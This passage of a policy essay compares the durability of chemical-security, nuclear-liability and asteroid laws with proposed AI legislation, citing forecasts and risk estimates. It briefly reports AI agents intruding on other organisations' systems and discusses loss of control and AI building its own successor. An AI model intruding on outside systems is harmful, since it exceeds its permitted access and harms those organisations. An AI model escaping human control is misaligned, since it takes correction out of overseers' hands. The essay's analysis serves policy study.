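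Paul's complaint had some basis, since government auditors had found overlapping requirements in six of eight other chemical-security programmes. But they had also found gaps, and the programme's expiry on 28 July left much larger ones. A month later CISA's director, Jen Easterly, warned in Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) that the risk was growing every day. A later attempt to revive the programme through the annual defence bill failed. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that CISA's staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 financial years. Owners can also no longer check their employees against the terrorist watchlist. About 89 million people live or work near a high-risk site.

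Industry supported both laws, so support alone does not explain why only Price–Anderson lasted. The reason is probably what companies lose when each law expires. If Price–Anderson expired, existing reactors would keep their protection but new ones could not get it, so anyone planning to build a reactor would lobby hard for renewal. When the chemical programme expired, companies lost the watchlist checks they valued but also escaped a set of duties, so few had a reason to treat renewal as urgent. Short extensions also gave opponents frequent chances to stop the programme, and it ended when they blocked one extension.

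Two laws cannot establish a rule, but they fit Patashnik's argument that reforms last when somebody has a stake in them. They also suggest that it matters who benefits when part of an AI bill expires. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and AI companies would then be free of the tests, much as chemical companies were freed from their security plans. The draft Great American AI Act instead put a time limit on its override of state laws, which companies want. They would have had to ask Congress for an extension after three years, and Congress could have demanded stronger safety rules in exchange. The duties that California's SB 53 places on companies do not expire, so they do not depend on renewal.

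A law that lasts may still do little to prevent accidents. Price–Anderson mainly compensates victims, although Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks a similar law for AI would also make accidents less likely. Developers would be liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, even if nobody proved them careless, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout reasons that the companies that most underestimate the danger are the most likely to win a race, and that a yearly premium would make them pay for a risk they would otherwise ignore. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect them. When a nuclear utility once ignored warnings from a body run by the industry's own companies, that body took the warnings to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost the job.

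Insurance works less well for the worst outcomes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that nuclear insurers are good at pricing the risks they carry, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes about what counts as an AI incident. Nobody would be left to claim after human extinction, as Wiener noted of lawsuits. Trout's proposal covers only insurable losses, so it might make a developer more careful about a $10 billion cyberattack but add little protection against extinction.

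### Where AI differs from asteroids and pandemics

No industry lobbied against finding asteroids, but AI companies are rich and organised, and they have already helped weaken California's law. Law professor Kolt (2024) argues that the industry overwhelmingly prioritises its systems' capabilities over their safety. Industry opposition makes strict AI laws harder to pass than the asteroid law was, and later amendments more likely to weaken them.

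But the industry is not united. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. Industry support may also not be enough to keep a law in force, as the chemical programme shows, but a senator who wants to regulate AI can now quote people who build it.

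AI also lacks anything like the asteroid survey's 90% target. Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that a government can be right to regulate a risk it cannot quantify. This answers the objection that officials should wait for better numbers, but it doesn't help them tell whether a law is working. Auditors can count late reports or missing safety plans, but a company could have neither while its models became more dangerous. Neglect is therefore easier to hide without a measure of progress. It may not be much more common, because Congress underfunded the asteroid survey for years even though the percentage of asteroids found was public.

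Unlike asteroids, AI is built by people, so a government could in principle remove the danger by ordering companies to stop, without buying a telescope or a vaccine. After an accident, there would also be someone to sue and someone to blame, which gives politicians a reason to act. But stopping AI would mean giving up its benefits, and developers can change their methods to stay outside a rule. Human control over AI development therefore makes effective laws possible but politically harder to pass.

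AI also causes smaller incidents, which Birkland's theory suggests should help prompt legislatures to act. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that by October 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems. In the five national polls it compares, between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

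Worse incidents seem likely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050 and, if one did occur, even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these gives:

62% × 50% = 31%

So legislators have roughly a one in three chance of seeing such a disaster by 2035. In this respect AI is closer to pandemics than to asteroids, and pandemics have attracted far more money. Pandemics have also shown that a disaster can divide people. In one October poll, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that gap could grow if one party becomes closely identified with the issue.

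Present harms could also draw legislators' attention away from catastrophes. Cruz, for example, cancelled a Senate committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety, where there are already obvious victims. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics complain of the opposite problem, that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to workers' rights.

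The last difference is that AI may leave legislatures less time to act. Congress gave NASA 15 years to find asteroids, and finishing 19 years late adds little danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

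Other forecasters expect slower progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to succeed by 2030 at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) expected this by 2028. Even these dates leave far less than 15 years, and if the faster forecasts are right, an AI law as late as the asteroid survey will have failed completely.

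### Estimates of the risk

Well-known figures in AI disagree about the chance of disaster by a factor of hundreds. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several of their estimates, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes another from Anthropic's head of alignment science. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered one version of the question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed worked through their reasons together.

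| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | 99.99% | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome | 10–25% | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Existential catastrophe | 10–20% | Scribner |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% | Shendruk |
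| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk* |
| Panel of experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | *Adversarial collaboration* |
| Sceptics, mainly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | *Adversarial collaboration* |

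The estimates differ partly because the questions do. Some ask about losing control of society, which is more likely than losing every human life. The estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, probably because worried people chose to attend.

Shendruk objects that the numbers are not based on data and make a guess look scientific. Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "just giving you their gut feeling". The AI researcher Yann LeCun also calls any figure a wild guess, but considers the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

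In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. Klainerman accepts that AI systems can improve parts of the software they learn with, but sees no sign of self-sustaining improvement. As a comparison, Klainerman notes that biologists can make many components of a cell but still cannot assemble a living one.

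The comparison is a fair reason not to assume that AI progress will accelerate by itself. But AI already contributes to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, a model from April 2026 did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. A catastrophe also doesn't require AI to improve itself without help, since people could use existing systems to make a weapon or attack a power grid.

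The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* measured accuracy in a 2022 forecasting tournament after 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts had given 8.6%. AI achieved it in July 2025. Yet across all the resolved questions, participants' accuracy had almost no connection with how likely they thought extinction was. The results are a reason to doubt forecasts of slow AI progress, but they do not show whose estimate of the danger is right.

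### If the risk is not low

The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states a simple rule: the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Even the sceptics' 0.12% does not pass that test. If the catastrophe killed eight billion people, the expected toll over the roughly 75 years to 2100 would be:

0.12% × 8 billion ÷ 75 ≈ 128,000 deaths a year

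That is about 1,400 times the National Research Council's estimate for asteroids, so "low-probability" is a misleading description of AI risk unless the true figure is far lower than these sceptics think. Whether any particular AI law is worth its cost still depends on Parson's question of how much the law reduces the danger.

A higher estimate also undermines one explanation of why legislatures neglect catastrophes. In the earlier example, a senator had a 0.06% chance of seeing a rare disaster during a six-year term. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% in ten years, the equivalent figure is:

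1 − (1 − 0.1)^(6/10) ≈ 6%

This estimate is a hundred times higher, and the danger threatens the senator's own life as well as the voters'. A senator who believed the estimate would have a strong selfish reason to act, so Posner's point about short horizons would explain very little.

Most senators evidently do not believe that the risk from AI is high, or do not think that a law would help. Legislatures respond to the dangers their members perceive, so if members think a high risk is low, they may give it no more attention than an asteroid. If senators changed their minds, they could act very quickly, as Britain's Parliament did with the Coronavirus Act. Duties to plan for a catastrophe would then look inadequate, and a pause or a ban would be much easier to defend.

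### What to expect from each kind of provision

The argument from the earlier record is therefore strong for AI provisions that rely on public money or officials' effort. It is weaker for duties on companies, where the more likely problem is that lobbying and narrow definitions leave little for the law to enforce. The table lists testable predictions that follow from this.

| Provision | Nearest earlier counterpart | Likely weak point | What would prove this wrong |
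|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment duty | The risk assessment in the 2022 catastrophe law | Officials deliver a document and nothing follows | By the end of 2028, Congress funds a safety measure that the Pentagon's report on advanced AI recommends |
| Published framework | Chemical plants' security plans | Companies promise less over time | By the end of 2028, most large developers' frameworks set more measurable limits than in January 2026 |
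| Incident report | The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks | Definitions that come too late or cover too little | The next time AI agents attack an outside company without injuring anyone, the developer reports it on time under a state law |
| Audit | Nuclear insurers' inspections | Auditors lose nothing if a disaster follows | By the end of 2029, an Illinois audit finds a serious failing and the company holds back a model because of it |
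| Approval before release | Nuclear reactor licensing | Pressure to approve faster | Five years after such a law takes effect, officials have refused a model and Congress has not loosened the rules |
| Ban | The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy | Rival countries do not join | Either chamber of Congress passes a ban on superintelligence before January 2029 |

The Pentagon's report is a slightly unfair test of duties to assess risks, because the armed forces want advanced AI for themselves and may get money to build it. The test should therefore count only spending to reduce the danger from AI.

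Published frameworks are weaker in design than the chemical plans, because the government had to approve those plans against common standards, while California accepts whatever limits a company chooses. A federal duty to publish could also start late. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a bill that would have prevented another delay to a rule requiring manufacturers to report on "forever chemicals" (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

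For incident reports, the choice is partly between speed and breadth. In 2022 Congress ordered critical industries to report cyberattacks but let CISA decide which companies had to comply. The final rule was due in October 2025. Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that CISA sent it for White House review a year late, after many companies had asked for a narrower rule. If a federal AI law passed in 2027 and took as long, companies would not have to report until about 2031, well after the date in Clark's forecast. California wrote its definitions into the law, so reporting began within months, but those definitions did not clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

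Nuclear insurers inspect plants because they will have to pay after an accident, while Illinois's auditors will have only their reputations at risk. A legislature could strengthen audits by making auditors share liability, though fewer firms might then offer them.

A requirement for approval before release would probably last, because companies that cannot sell without a licence have a reason to want the licensing office properly staffed. They also have a reason to ask for quicker decisions. In 2024 Congress told the nuclear regulator to license reactors more efficiently (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Energy*, 2025). Governments may restrict AI models even without a licensing law. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after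 the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already public.

A ban has the least encouraging precedent. According to Hatz, leaders seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work for a few years after the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan, apparently because it would have preserved American dominance. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties. Slowing down AI has more support now than most catastrophe laws had. Over half of the AI researchers in one survey supported it, as *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November. But many people who want AI companies to slow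 down would not vote for a permanent ban, especially if they expected China to carry on.
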